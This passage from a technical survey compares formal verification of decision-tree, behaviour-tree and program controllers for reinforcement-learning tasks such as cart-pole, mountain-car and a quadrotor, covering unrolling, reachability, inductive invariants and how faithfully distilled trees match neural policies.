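In the simplified Pong of Bastani and colleagues, a ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, with a paddle at the bottom. The five state variables are the ball's two coordinates, its two velocities and the paddle's position. A 31-node tree moves the paddle left or right or leaves it in place. The ball bounces without losing speed, so the dynamics are piecewise linear and the formula can represent them exactly.

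The tree should never let the paddle miss the ball. This property has no time limit, but a formula covering a limited number of steps is enough to prove it. Bastani and colleagues assume that the ball's vertical speed is at least 1 unit per step and does not change when the ball bounces. A ball that starts in the upper half of the screen therefore returns there within 40 steps, unless the paddle misses it. A proof that covers every start in the upper half applies again each time the ball returns, so it holds for endless play.

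Unrolling 40 steps takes 40 copies of the tree. A tree with 16 leaves then has 16^40 leaf sequences, or about 10^48, yet Z3 finished every check in just under 5 seconds.

The tree had earned the maximum reward in 50 test games, but the first check found that the paddle can oscillate near the edge of the screen and miss the ball. The network that the tree imitates did not have this flaw, though it may have others. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One adds a test at the top of the tree that gives the affected states a safer action. The other lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9 without changing the tree. They used Z3 to prove both repaired versions correct.

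For cart-pole, Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for 10 steps, using linearised dynamics and the standard start box. The problem is easy because a three-node tree was enough for a perfect reward, and its two leaves allow only 2^10 = 1,024 leaf sequences in 10 steps. The horizon is also very short. In Gymnasium's equations, a controller that always pushes the same way takes about nine steps to tip an upright pole past the 12-degree limit, so the proof rules out little more than controllers that barely react.

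Bastani and colleagues also proved a cart-pole property with no time horizon. For their three-node tree with a linear control law in each leaf, they searched for a Lyapunov function, which is zero when the system is at rest in its target state, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every run. If such a function exists, the pole settles upright from every state where the function is below a certain level. The search took 3.9 seconds with a polynomial approximation of the dynamics, and the resulting region includes all states whose variables are within 0.03 of zero. A method that checks the state space piece by piece had covered 10^−15 of the region's volume after more than ten minutes.

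Tree size hardly affects this calculation, because it uses only the leaf that contains the upright state. The argument has a gap, though, because the paper takes the part of the stable region inside this leaf, and a run that starts there could still cross into another leaf and receive a different force. Closing the gap requires a level low enough that all states below it fit inside the leaf.

### Four systems on a laptop

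Schilling and colleagues verified trees for a quadrotor drone, cart-pole, mountain-car and the acrobot, a two-link pendulum. They ran their set-splitting method on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. The paper gives two different times for most of the systems and does not explain the difference. Its table, which averages ten runs, lists 84 seconds for the quadrotor, 15 for cart-pole and 7 for mountain-car, while the text gives 6.5 minutes, 40 seconds and 16 seconds. The times below come from the table unless noted.

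The quadrotor tree is by far the largest, with 177 nodes and depth 10. The state is the drone's position and velocity in three dimensions, and each leaf holds one of eight combinations of pitch, roll and thrust. The drone must follow a planned path without leaving a safety corridor. Its two horizontal coordinates start anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05, and the other four variables start at zero. The proof covers 30 control periods of 0.2 time units each.

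The acrobot's controller has to swing the free end of the pendulum above a given height. Schilling and colleagues verified two trees for it, one with 7 nodes in 101 seconds and one with 9 nodes in 113 seconds. Both are about twenty times smaller than the quadrotor tree but took longer to verify.

The dynamics and the horizon probably explain this. A leaf of the quadrotor tree fixes pitch, roll and thrust, so the drone's acceleration is constant until the next decision. The acrobot's links pull on each other, and their accelerations depend on sines, cosines and squared velocities. The acrobot's horizon is also longer, at 500 control periods compared with the quadrotor's 30. The acrobot's start set is tiny. It consists of a single point and a box 0.001 radians wide in each of the two angles, with both links at rest.

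For cart-pole, Schilling and colleagues enlarged the standard start set by adding a second box in which the pole's angular velocity ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, and the five-node tree still passed verification. The nine-node mountain-car tree accelerates left while the car is rolling left at more than 0.004 per step, accelerates right while the car is moving right through the valley, and coasts once the car is past x = −0.37 on the way up. The car reaches the goal within 132 steps from every position in the start set.

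Schilling and colleagues write that tree size is "not necessarily a good measure for complexity", and their verification times support this. They could not verify a version of cart-pole in which the pole starts hanging down and the controller has to swing it up first. They made only a preliminary attempt and do not say whether time, memory or precision was the problem.

The quadrotor also allows a comparison with a neural network, because the tree imitates one that an earlier paper had verified. *Verisig* (2018) describes a tool that turns a network into an equivalent hybrid automaton and passes it to the reachability tool Flow*. To limit the approximation error, the quadrotor analysis divided the start set into 16 parts. Each took 10 to 59 minutes, for a total of 7.5 hours. The tree needed no division, and its verification took 84 seconds, which is about 320 times faster. If the tree's time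 is instead the 6.5 minutes given in the text, the factor is about 70.

The tree structure may not explain all of this difference. The network also chooses from eight fixed actions, and *Verisig* attributes the long running times to this, because the tool had to follow every sequence of actions over 30 steps. A tree has the same problem in principle. The two analyses also used different reachability tools, and Schilling and colleagues fitted their tree to only 500 recorded decisions, so its boundaries may be simpler than the network's in the region where the drone flies. Marzari and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for neural controllers in general: over-approximations become looser as the horizon grows, and dividing the sets to tighten them takes more computation.

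### Depth-7 trees on cart-pole

König and colleagues attempted a harder version of cart-pole. They trained trees of depth 7 directly with reinforcement learning, instead of having them imitate a network. The dynamics are nonlinear, the start box and failure limits come from Gymnasium, and the proof has to cover 200 steps.

Their main interest is repairing trees that fail verification. When the verifier finds a set that leaves the safe region, it uses the recorded actions to trace the set back 10 steps, to states from which a better controller might still have avoided the failure. Half of the new training episodes start from these states. After 100,000 training steps, the verifier checks the new tree, which replaces the old one if it is verified for at least as many steps. This can repeat up to 11 times.

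Over 48 runs, the mean number of verified steps rose from 63.8 to at least 85.1 after two rounds and at least 92.7 at the end. The later figures are lower bounds because 40 of the 48 runs ended when the verifier ran out of memory. None reached 200 steps. A control experiment with the same loop but only ordinary start states reached a mean of at least 85.2 steps, and 26 of its 48 runs ran out of memory.

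The first and last of these figures measure different things. The analysis of every original tree stopped at an apparent violation, because König and colleagues selected trees for which this happened before memory ran out. They kept 12 training seeds that met this condition and excluded 13 that did not. The figure of 63.8 steps is therefore the mean time for which the selected trees appeared safe, and a different selection could have given a different mean.

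Retraining then delayed the violations until memory became the limit. The number of runs that ran out of memory was 17 after one round, 30 after three and 40 after seven. The rise to 92.7 steps came from better trees, since the verifier did not change.

Time did not limit the verification, which took a median of 180 seconds on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. König and colleagues started from one undivided box, so verifying smaller parts one after another might have gone further with the same memory. Their test with 16 parts supports this, since it often got past the original violation, but it covered only the part of the start set that led to the violation.

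König and colleagues also applied their verifier to 21 cart-pole trees distilled with VIPER, with size limits from 2 to 128 leaves. It proved none of them safe for 200 steps. In simulation, 20 of the trees failed before step 200, so even a verifier with unlimited memory could not have proved those 20 safe.

### Why mountain-car was easier

On mountain-car, the same loop produced complete proofs in 53 of 60 runs. In these runs, the car provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every start position between −0.6 and −0.4. Before retraining, the verifier could prove this for an average of 55.7% of the parts of the start range, and it could not complete the proof for any tree. The control experiment with ordinary start states produced complete proofs in 46 of 60 runs. The 60 runs are not independent, since they all began from six distinct policies.

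The median time to verify all 16,384 parts of the start set was 23 seconds. Dividing the start set this finely is practical because only the car's position varies at the start, whereas in cart-pole all four variables vary.

The action also changes much less often for the car than for the pole. A car building up speed can keep accelerating in one direction for a whole swing, and the nine-node tree of Schilling and colleagues does so for most of the way. A controller that balances a pole with pushes of fixed strength has to switch between left and right every few steps for as long as the run lasts, and at each switch a reachable set may straddle a threshold.

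Their version of mountain-car also has continuous actions, so neighbouring leaves can hold similar forces, and when a threshold cuts a set, the pieces may stay close together. In cart-pole, every leaf holds a full push to the left or to the right.

Finally, the 200-step limit affects the proofs differently in the two tasks. A mountain-car proof stops following a set once the set reaches the goal, and the reward for this version of the task favours controllers that get there in far fewer than 200 steps. A cart-pole proof has to follow every set until step 200.

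### The comparison with earlier ten-step proofs

König and colleagues write that their cart-pole proofs reach about nine times further than prior work, comparing 92.7 steps with the 10 steps in the papers by Bastani and colleagues and in *MoËT*. Bastani and colleagues chose the 10-step horizon to replace an infinite one, and *MoËT* adopted it along with their linear dynamics, so it was not a measured limit. Neither paper reports trying a longer one on cart-pole. A solver that needs 1.5 seconds for 10 steps could presumably have handled more, and in toy Pong the same method handled a 40-step bound with a larger tree.

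It is unclear how many steps the 2018 proof could have covered. Chang and colleagues, who accounted for the error in their piecewise linear approximation, could not solve unrolled cart-pole formulas beyond 10 steps within 60,000 seconds. Ten steps may therefore be close to the limit for a single formula with realistic dynamics, but the 2018 proof is not evidence of this.

The comparison also omits the cart-pole proof by Schilling and colleagues, which covers 25 control periods and then, through a fixpoint, unlimited time. That proof has a longer horizon than any of König and colleagues' runs, but it is for a much smaller tree and covers only the pole, while König and colleagues also check that the cart stays on the track. König and colleagues' result is better described as the longest of these proofs for depth-7 trees under the full cart-pole failure conditions.

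For mountain-car, König and colleagues contrast their proof, which covers all start positions, with related proofs that cover only 15 to 30% of them. They leave out *Verisig*, which contains a proof for a neural mountain-car controller that covers 95% of the start positions. That analysis divided the start range into 13 parts and verified 12 of them, in about three hours altogether. The remaining part, from −0.6 to −0.59, contained a real counterexample, a run from −0.6 that earned a reward of only 88 when the property required at least 90. The car still reached the goal in that run, since reaching it earns 100 and everything else reduces the reward.

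### The cases side by side

The table's times for Schilling and colleagues come from the table in their paper. For König and colleagues, the table gives the median time of one verification, without retraining.

| Case | Tree | Dynamics | Start set | Horizon | Time | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bastani and colleagues, toy Pong | 31 nodes | piecewise linear | ball in the upper half | 40 steps, then unlimited by induction | under 5 s | failure found, proved after either repair |
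| Bastani and colleagues, cart-pole | 3 nodes suffice for full reward | linear approximation | ±0.05 in 4 variables | 10 steps | 1.5 s | proved |
| Schilling and colleagues, quadrotor | 177 nodes, depth 10 | constant acceleration per action, continuous time | ±0.05 in 2 of 6 variables | 30 periods | 84 s | proved |
| Schilling and colleagues, cart-pole | 5 nodes, depth 2 | nonlinear, continuous time | ±0.05 in 4 variables, plus a second box | 25 periods, then unlimited for the pole | 15 s | proved |
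| Schilling and colleagues, acrobot | 7 nodes, depth 2 | nonlinear, continuous time | a point and a box 0.001 wide in 2 of 4 variables | 500 periods | 101 s | proved |
| Schilling and colleagues, acrobot | 9 nodes, depth 3 | as above | as above | 500 periods | 113 s | proved |
| Schilling and colleagues, mountain-car | 9 nodes, depth 3 | nonlinear, discrete time | 30% of start positions | 200 steps, 132 needed | 7 s | proved |
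| König and colleagues, cart-pole | depth 7 | nonlinear, discrete time | ±0.05 in 4 variables | 200 steps | 180 s | mean of at least 92.7 steps, 40 of 48 runs out of memory |
| König and colleagues, mountain-car | depth 7 | nonlinear, discrete time | all start positions, in 16,384 parts | 200 steps | 23 s | 53 of 60 runs proved |

Almost any two rows differ in several ways besides tree size, so plotting time against size would not show the effect of size alone. The two mountain-car rows, for example, have different start sets, types of action, set representations and hardware. One analysis took 7 seconds on a laptop, while the other took 23 seconds on a workstation GPU and covered more than three times the range of start positions.

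The acrobot rows come closest to a controlled comparison, since the system, start set, tool and computer are the same. The tree with two more nodes took 12% longer to verify. But the trees are different policies that send the pendulum along different paths, so the increase may not be due to size.

Correcting for the choice of tool would not be simple either. Jain and colleagues ran their predicate-abstraction method and the general model checker nuXmv on the same tree ensembles. Their method was faster on Blocksworld, but on Beluga some configurations of nuXmv outperformed it when the policy could choose only among applicable actions. nuXmv's own version of explicit predicate abstraction ran out of memory on every benchmark.

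A direct comparison would be easy to set up for cart-pole. Schilling and colleagues print their five-node tree and its equations in full, so others could run König and colleagues' verifier on it, or give it to Z3 and increase the horizon until the solver no longer finishes.

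## Program controllers: length, branching and loops

In a decision tree, each test lies on its own branch, and a run stops testing as soon as it reaches a leaf. In a program, conditionals can also follow one another. Suppose a controller starts with a = 0 and then adjusts the force a in a series of steps:

- if θ > 0.01, add −1 to a
- if ω > 0.2, add −2 to a
- and so on, for ten conditionals.

A program with ten conditional adjustments, each two lines long, has about twenty lines. A run can take or skip each adjustment, so the program has up to 2^10 = 1,024 paths. A tree with ten tests has 11 leaves and therefore 11 paths. Over ten control steps, the number of paths is at most 2^100 (about 10^30) for the program and 11^10 (about 2.6 × 10^10) for the tree.

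The number of lines does not show this difference. If the same ten conditions form an else-if chain, the program stops checking at the first one that holds, so it has 11 paths and is a lopsided tree.

Many of the 1,024 paths may be impossible. If all ten conditions compare θ with different constants, only 11 paths can occur. If the thresholds are split 3, 3, 2 and 2 among the four cart-pole variables, they cut the state space into 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 boxes, so at most 144 paths can occur.

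This limit no longer applies when the program changes the values it tests. Suppose a program doubles a number y between 0 and 1, then subtracts 1 if the result is at least 1. If it repeats this ten times, the results of the ten tests are the first ten binary digits of the starting y, so each of the 1,024 possible paths occurs for some starting value. The program has about thirty lines and a single input, but a tree that computes the same final y, with a linear formula in each leaf, needs 1,024 leaves.

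### One formula for all paths

A verifier could write a separate formula for every path, but the usual method gives a variable a new name each time the program assigns to it. This is static single assignment form, or SSA. The controller above becomes

a₁ = if θ > 0.01 then a₀ − 1 else a₀

a₂ = if ω > 0.2 then a₁ − 2 else a₁

and so on up to a₁₀. Both ways through the first conditional end in a₁, so the formula contains the rest of the program only once. Ten conditionals need ten definitions, and ten control steps need a hundred. The formula grows in proportion to both the program's length and the horizon.

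There are still 2^100 combinations of outcomes, but the solver can sometimes ignore most of them. If the last line of the program limits a to between −1 and 1, and the system is safe for every force in that range, the solver can prove safety without deciding any of the ten conditions. If safety depends on the exact force, the solver may have to check many combinations.

Reachability tools can similarly either keep a separate set for each path, with up to 1,024 sets after one call, or merge the sets after each conditional, which loses the connection between a condition and its effect. For example, after "if x > 0 then a = 1, else a = −1", a merged box includes unreachable states, such as those with x > 0 and a = −1, or with a = 0.

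### Loops, memory and nonlinear arithmetic

If a loop has a fixed maximum number of passes, a verifier can copy its body that many times. A loop with three conditionals and up to 20 passes becomes 60 conditionals per call, or 12,000 over 200 control steps, although the source code is only a few lines. A loop without a known maximum requires a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and after each pass, so that checking one pass covers any number of them.

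Loops can also extend over many control steps. In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024) study programs that steer an agent across a plane divided into polygonal regions, each of which allows only certain directions of movement. A program is a sequence of loops, and each loop repeats a set of movement rules until the agent reaches a particular edge. The program must therefore store which loop it is in, and a verifier must track this along with the agent's position.

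One of their examples shows why a single action per region is not always enough. The shortest path to the target crosses the same triangle twice, first to the right and later to the left. Their rules can handle this because each rule depends on where the agent is on the region's edge. A tree without memory would have to divide the triangle into smaller parts. This is possible because a shortest path never visits the same point twice, but it makes the tree larger.

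A controller that uses past readings needs extra state variables to store them, and the racing-car program of Verma and colleagues has four. The equations for these variables add little to an SMT formula because they only move each stored reading back one place per step.

Boxes are imprecise when a program uses stored readings. Suppose the error lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and changes by at most 0.01 per step, and the program uses the difference between the last two readings of it. That difference is at most 0.01 in size, but a box bounds each reading separately and so allows differences of up to 0.2, twenty times the true limit. A zonotope avoids most of this overestimate.

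Unlike trees with fixed actions or linear formulas, programs can also multiply state variables together. The constraints along a path are then nonlinear, and a linear program is no longer enough to check the path. Some algorithms can decide any polynomial formula over the real numbers, but the computation they need rises steeply with the number of variables. Nonlinear arithmetic in the controller can therefore make verification hard even if the physical system is linear.

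### Behaviour trees with up to 2,055 nodes

Behaviour trees, which work quite differently from decision trees, are a common form of control program for robots. At each control step, or "tick", execution starts at the root. Leaves check conditions or carry out actions, and every node returns success, failure or "running". A sequence node runs its children in order for as long as they succeed, and a selector node does so for as long as they fail. All nodes share a set of variables, so an action early in a tick can affect a check later in the same tick.

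*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates behaviour trees into input for the model checker nuXmv. The paper compares two encodings. The naive one has a transition for every visit to a node and another between ticks, so two ticks of a small drone controller take 15 transitions. It must also store which node is active and what each leaf has returned.

The other encoding, called fastforwarding, turns a whole tick into one transition. A tick contains no loops, so the encoding can give each new value of a variable its own name, as in static single assignment (SSA). If an action adds 1 to x, later nodes in the formula use x + 1, so no extra state variable is needed. The state consists of the variables' values at the start of the tick, plus one variable for each free choice within the tick.

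Both encodings were tested on a family of binary behaviour trees, with a limit of five minutes per check. The "branching" columns refer to a property in branching-time logic, which can express what remains possible from a state, such as "the drone can always still reach its goal". The "linear" columns refer to a property in linear-time logic, which describes what has to happen on every run, such as "the drone always eventually reaches its goal". If the drone may move in any direction at each tick, the branching property is true but the linear one is false, because the drone might fly back and forth forever.

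| Nodes | Branching, fastforwarding (s) | Branching, naive (s) | Linear, fastforwarding (s) | Linear, naive (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 135 | 0.06 | 4.62 | 1.31 | 35.49 |
| 263 | 0.11 | 53.03 | 4.27 | timeout |
| 519 | 0.24 | timeout | 13.62 | timeout |
| 2,055 | 2.24 | timeout | 153.65 | timeout |

With fastforwarding, the linear-time check takes a little over three times as long each time the tree doubles in size from 263 nodes upwards, so its time grows slightly more slowly than the square of the number of nodes. Both encodings use the same tool and trees, so the gap between them comes from the encoding alone. At 263 nodes, the naive model has about 2^226 possible states, of which the program can reach about 2^16. The fastforwarding model has about 2^10 possible states.

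We can infer little from these times about controllers for continuous systems. The benchmark has only a counter and a true-or-false variable, and with fastforwarding even the largest tree gives a model with 8,200 states, so nuXmv can represent the reachable states exactly. By contrast, a pole's angle and angular velocity have infinitely many values, and the sets in a reachability analysis deform and split as the physics moves them. The tool accepts unbounded real variables, but all the published results are for finite models.

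The variables also strongly affect checking time, as another test in the same paper shows. A behaviour tree with more than 30 nodes controls a drone on a grid of whole-number coordinates with about 300,000 positions. Checking that the drone stays within its height limits took 87 seconds, far longer than the branching-time check of the 2,055-node tree. Some of the drone tree's nodes remember which child was running. After Serbinowska and colleagues rewrote the tree to keep such information in the shared variables instead, the number of reachable states fell from about 7.5 million to 95,000 and the check took half a second.

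The memory in the original version also caused a fault. When the battery is low, the drone starts flying to a new position. At the next tick, the tree resumes that action and skips the battery checks, so the drone may fail to land if the battery becomes critical in the meantime.

### Proofs that do not depend on the horizon

Both unrolling and step-by-step reachability follow the closed loop through time. An inductive invariant makes this unnecessary. It is a set of states that

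1. contains every start state,
2. contains no unsafe state, and
3. is closed under the closed loop, meaning that one control step from any state in the set leads to a state in the set.

No run can leave such a set, so the system is safe for unlimited time.

The earlier two-leaf tree adds 1 to x if x ≤ 0 and subtracts 1 otherwise, with the start set [−0.4, 0.6]. If states with |x| > 1 are unsafe, the interval [−1, 1] is an invariant. The leaf for x ≤ 0 moves [−1, 0] to [0, 1], and the other leaf moves (0, 1] to (−1, 0]. The third condition thus takes one check per leaf, so a tree with L leaves needs L checks instead of one for each of up to L^T sequences. For the program with ten conditionals in a row, the same condition takes up to 1,024 checks, one for each path, or one query with the merged formula.

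Finding an invariant is the hard part. The start set in this example is not an invariant, because the tree moves x = 0 to 1. In cart-pole, the safe set is not an invariant either, because a pole that leans 11.5 degrees and is falling outwards at one radian per second is within the 12-degree limit but will be past it at the next decision. An invariant has to exclude such states and contain all the start states. The fixpoint checks in reachability analysis are one way to find one. Other methods start from a guess at its shape and solve for the details.

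### Programs built together with their invariants

Zhu, Magill and colleagues take the second approach in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They look for a polynomial E of the state variables that is positive on all unsafe states, at most zero on all start states, and never increases during a control step. The states with E ≤ 0 then form an invariant. The user chooses the polynomial's maximum degree, and a numerical solver looks for the coefficients.

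The program starts as a single linear control law that imitates a neural network. If the solver finds no invariant for it, the method tries again with a smaller region of start states, halving its size each time. When a proof succeeds, the method looks for a start state that the invariant does not cover and builds another control law from there. For one test system, a nonlinear oscillator with state (x, y), the result was:

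- If E₁(x, y) ≤ 0, return 0.39x − 1.41y.
- Otherwise, if E₂(x, y) ≤ 0, return 0.88x − 2.34y.
- Otherwise, abort.

E₁ and E₂ are polynomials of degree 4. In the first region, the first law applies and keeps the state there. In the part of the second region outside the first, the second law applies and keeps the state in the second region. If the state enters the overlap, the first law takes over. The union of the two regions is therefore invariant, and neither proof depends on how often the program switches. With k branches, the method needs k successful proofs.

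The method adds a branch only when the existing invariants leave some start states uncovered, so the size of the program is partly a result of how hard the proof was. If programs with more branches take longer to verify, the extra branches are not necessarily the cause.

Zhu and colleagues applied the method to 15 systems, and 11 of the programs needed only one branch. The times below include both imitating the network and doing the proof.

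| System | State variables | Branches | Time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car suspension | 4 | 1 | 41 |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 67 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 1,107 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 998 |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 4 | 609 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 1 | 1,217 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 618 |

The cost of verification depends on the degree of the polynomial invariant, but not on the horizon. For the pendulum, the solver found no suitable invariant of degree 2 within two hours. Verification took 22.6 seconds with degree 4 and 23.6 seconds with degree 8. For the platoon of eight cars, it took 173 seconds with degree 2, 540 seconds with degree 4, and more than two hours with degree 8.

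The number of coefficients helps explain this. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n + d)! / (n! d!) coefficients. For the pendulum's two variables, this gives 15 at degree 4 and 45 at degree 8. For 16 variables, it gives 153 at degree 2, 4,845 at degree 4 and 735,471 at degree 8.

The cart-pole program has a proof for unlimited time, whereas König and colleagues' depth-7 trees have no proof even for 200 steps. However, the tasks differ. Zhu and colleagues let the controller vary the force continuously, and they allow the pole to lean up to 30 degrees but require the cart to stay within 0.3 metres of the centre. Their proof also applies to a simple step-by-step approximation of the differential equations, and it does not cover the motion between decisions.

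### Linear regions and repeated proofs

In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) use programs to keep a neural network safe while it learns. Their system, REVEL, lets the network act if its action is certain to lead to a state in a verified set. Otherwise a program called the shield takes over. The shield divides the state space along linear boundaries and applies a different linear control law in each region.

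REVEL updates the shield five times during training, and each update involves many proofs. In an update, REVEL divides a region in two, adjusts the control law in each half to imitate the network more closely, and verifies a whole range of control laws around the current one before taking a step. The proofs use hand-built piecewise linear bounds on the dynamics and abstract interpretation, which computes over-approximations of the reachable states.

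Shield updates took between 56 and 27,818 seconds per benchmark. Excluding the benchmarks where updates were unusually quick, they took 87% of the training time on average across the remaining eight. In the driving tasks, allowing movement in two dimensions instead of one roughly doubled the update time, from 9,401 to 19,492 seconds without noise and from 12,793 to 25,514 seconds with noise. The paper does not report how many regions the shields had, so it is unclear how update time depends on shield size.

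In their experiments, Anderson and colleagues prove safety only for a fixed number T of steps from any state in the verified set, although they describe their method in terms of inductive invariants. Whenever the network acts, the system enters that set again and the count of T steps restarts. If the shield stays in control for more than T steps in a row, safety is no longer guaranteed.

### Conditionals without splits

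A third method avoids branching by changing what "if" means. Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, train programs such as this one for an oscillator with state (x₁, x₂):

- If 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 ≥ 0, return 6.79x₁ − 8.56x₂ + 0.35.
- Otherwise, return 11.01x₁ − 13.50x₂ + 8.71.

The controllers take a weighted average of the two formulas instead of switching abruptly between them. The first formula has weight 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the left-hand side of the condition, and the second has the rest. One formula has nearly all the weight far from the boundary, but both contribute near it. For a fixed x₂, each has at least 1% of the weight across a band of x₁ values about 0.32 wide.

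The action now changes continuously with the state, so a reachable set does not split at the boundary. With ten conditionals in a row, the verifier would handle ten smooth functions at each control step instead of up to 1,024 sets. But each function adds some approximation error, and the proof applies only if the deployed controller uses the same weighted average.

Wang and Zhu verify the programs with the reachability tool Flow*. If a proof fails, they measure how far the computed sets violate the property and adjust the program's constants to reduce the violation. All 14 benchmarks ended with a proof. Seven needed such adjustments, which took between 2 and 196 seconds in total, including verification.

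Verifying the final program took between 0.25 and 233 seconds. Depth, the height of the program's syntax tree, did not predict the time. A quadrotor program of depth 5 took 2.2 seconds to verify, while programs of depth 2 took from 0.25 to 27 seconds. For cart-pole, with the standard start box and failure limits but a continuous force, a program of depth 3 took 9 seconds.

In three benchmarks, reachability analysis proved safety for unlimited time. For the pendulum, every run that starts with angle and angular velocity between −0.1 and 0.1 stays safe and is back in this box at the end of the horizon, so the same argument applies again from there. This proof took less than a second. The analysis still has to follow the runs for a limited number of steps, but the system may leave the box temporarily, which condition 3 of an inductive invariant would forbid.

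The paper also lists verification times for neural controllers on the same tasks, using the tools Verisig and ReachNN*. The programs were faster to verify on every benchmark except mountain-car, where verification took 233 seconds for the program and 52 seconds for a network with Verisig. Wang and Zhu say they do not intend this as a comparison of the tools. The networks are also different policies from the programs, so the times do not isolate the effect of writing the controller as a program.

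| Study | Program | State variables | Proof method | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 to 4 linear laws with polynomial conditions | 2 to 18 | invariant, unlimited time | 41 to 1,217 s, with synthesis |
| Anderson and colleagues | linear laws in regions with linear boundaries | 2 in mountain-car, more in two-dimensional driving | abstract interpretation, T steps | 56 to 27,818 s for all shield updates |
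| Wang and Zhu | smoothed conditionals with linear laws, depth 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 in most tasks | reachability, unlimited time in three cases | 0.25 to 233 s for the final proof |

### Finding invariants with language models

Marzari and colleagues write that methods based on safety certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". They are referring to neural certificates, which themselves need verification. Polynomial invariants also shift the work, from following the run to searching for a suitable set. Researchers have recently begun to use language models for this search. Some tasks in *BarrierBench* (2025), for example, require a model to propose a controller and a matching barrier function, which plays the role of E above.

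Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* that language models have shown promise in automating proofs about purely discrete software. Such proofs cover only the code, showing for example that it cannot crash with a memory error, whereas a closed-loop proof must also cover the physical system that the code controls.

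Kabra and colleagues built a system for this combination of code and physics. OpenAI's GPT-5 writes a proof script, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks it. If the check fails, the model summarises what went wrong and tries again. They tested the system on five control problems with nonlinear dynamics, including a train with air brakes and the cooling of a nuclear power plant. It proved all five, each within eight runs and a budget of 24 dollars, while KeYmaera X's built-in automation proved none. A version of the system that received the full list of failed attempts instead of a summary proved two. A human expert had needed three days for the cooling problem.

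These are hand-written models, not learned programs, and the experiments do not vary the length of the code. But the experiments show that a machine can find invariants when the number of loop passes and the time between decisions are both unlimited. In one model, a forest department has to keep predator and prey populations above minimum levels. It can add animals at certain times, but does not know how long it must wait for the next opportunity.

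The proof uses the equilibrium of the population equations, the point at which neither population changes. The loop invariant is that each population is between its minimum and its equilibrium value, inclusive. From any such state, the department can add enough animals to reach the equilibrium. The populations then stay there however long the wait is, so the invariant holds again at the next opportunity. The proof script has 49 lines and covers every allowed value of the growth and predation rates. In a 2025 competition for reachability tools, the task with the same type of population equations covered only 3.64 time units.

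## Fidelity to the original policy against ease of verification

A proof by unrolling, reachability analysis or an invariant covers only the controller used in the proof. When that controller is a surrogate for a neural network, the value of the proof depends on which of the two will run the real system.

### Deploying the tree or the network

If the tree itself runs as the controller, the proof is valid however badly the tree imitates the network, and poor imitation only reduces performance. Both Bastani et al. and König et al. treat the tree as the controller that will run.

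If the network controls the system but the proof is about the tree, a single state where they choose different actions can invalidate the conclusion for the network. If the two agreed in 99% of the states the system visits, and disagreements were independent from step to step, the chance of a 200-step run without any disagreement would be 0.99^200, or about 13%. To raise this chance to 99%, they would have to agree 99.995% of the time.

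Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent. Many will lie near the tree's boundaries, where one run may spend a long time and another none. With 99% agreement on average, the share of runs without any disagreement could be as low as 0, if every run contains two disagreements, or as high as 99%, if one run in a hundred disagrees throughout. An average over sampled states also doesn't measure agreement in states that nobody sampled. Chang and colleagues describe finding good measures of how well a distilled model approximates its network as an open problem.

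A sound proof about the network needs a bound on the disagreement between the network and the tree that holds in every state, and the reachable sets have to grow by that bound at every step. In the earlier example system x′ = x + u, if the network's u is always within 0.001 of the tree's, each step moves both ends of a reachable interval outwards by 0.001. After 200 steps, each end has moved by 0.2, even without any extra splits. In the system x′ = 2x + u, each step also doubles the error so far. After ten steps the error is 1.023, although the start set only reaches from −1 to 1.

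When the only actions are "left" and "right", the tree and the network cannot disagree by a small amount. Wherever they might differ, the analysis has to follow both actions, which creates additional sets. A network verifier could find these places by checking, for each leaf region, whether the network picks a different action from the tree anywhere inside it. This takes one query per leaf, and the queries don't involve the system's dynamics or a time horizon. But they are still network verification problems, which the tree was supposed to avoid.

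A failure in the tree also does not mean that the network fails. The toy Pong tree, for example, missed the ball in a case its teacher handled correctly.

### How VIPER chooses what to imitate

Fidelity can refer to actions or to return, and VIPER, the distillation algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, aims at return. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current controller and collect the states it visits. In the first round this is the teacher network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
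2. Label each state with the action the teacher would take, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from the data, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the training set with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree one test at a time.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in validation. Its first two steps come from an older imitation algorithm, DAGGER. They matter because a tree that makes mistakes reaches states its teacher never visits, and it needs training data for those states too.

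The third step is VIPER's addition. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the teacher expects if it takes action a in state s and then continues as usual, and let V(s) be the same quantity for the action it would actually choose. The weight of a state is

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all actions. In cart-pole, the weight is small when the pole is upright and at rest, because the controller can recover from either push. It is large when the pole is close to falling.

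Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show that how often a student agrees with its teacher's actions can be a misleading measure of how well it performs. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The teacher walks left and, just before the end, steps down to a goal worth T points. The right-hand end is worth T − α points, where α is between 0 and 1. A student that always walks left differs from the teacher at only one step, but misses the goal and earns nothing. A student that always walks right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, yet earns nearly the maximum.

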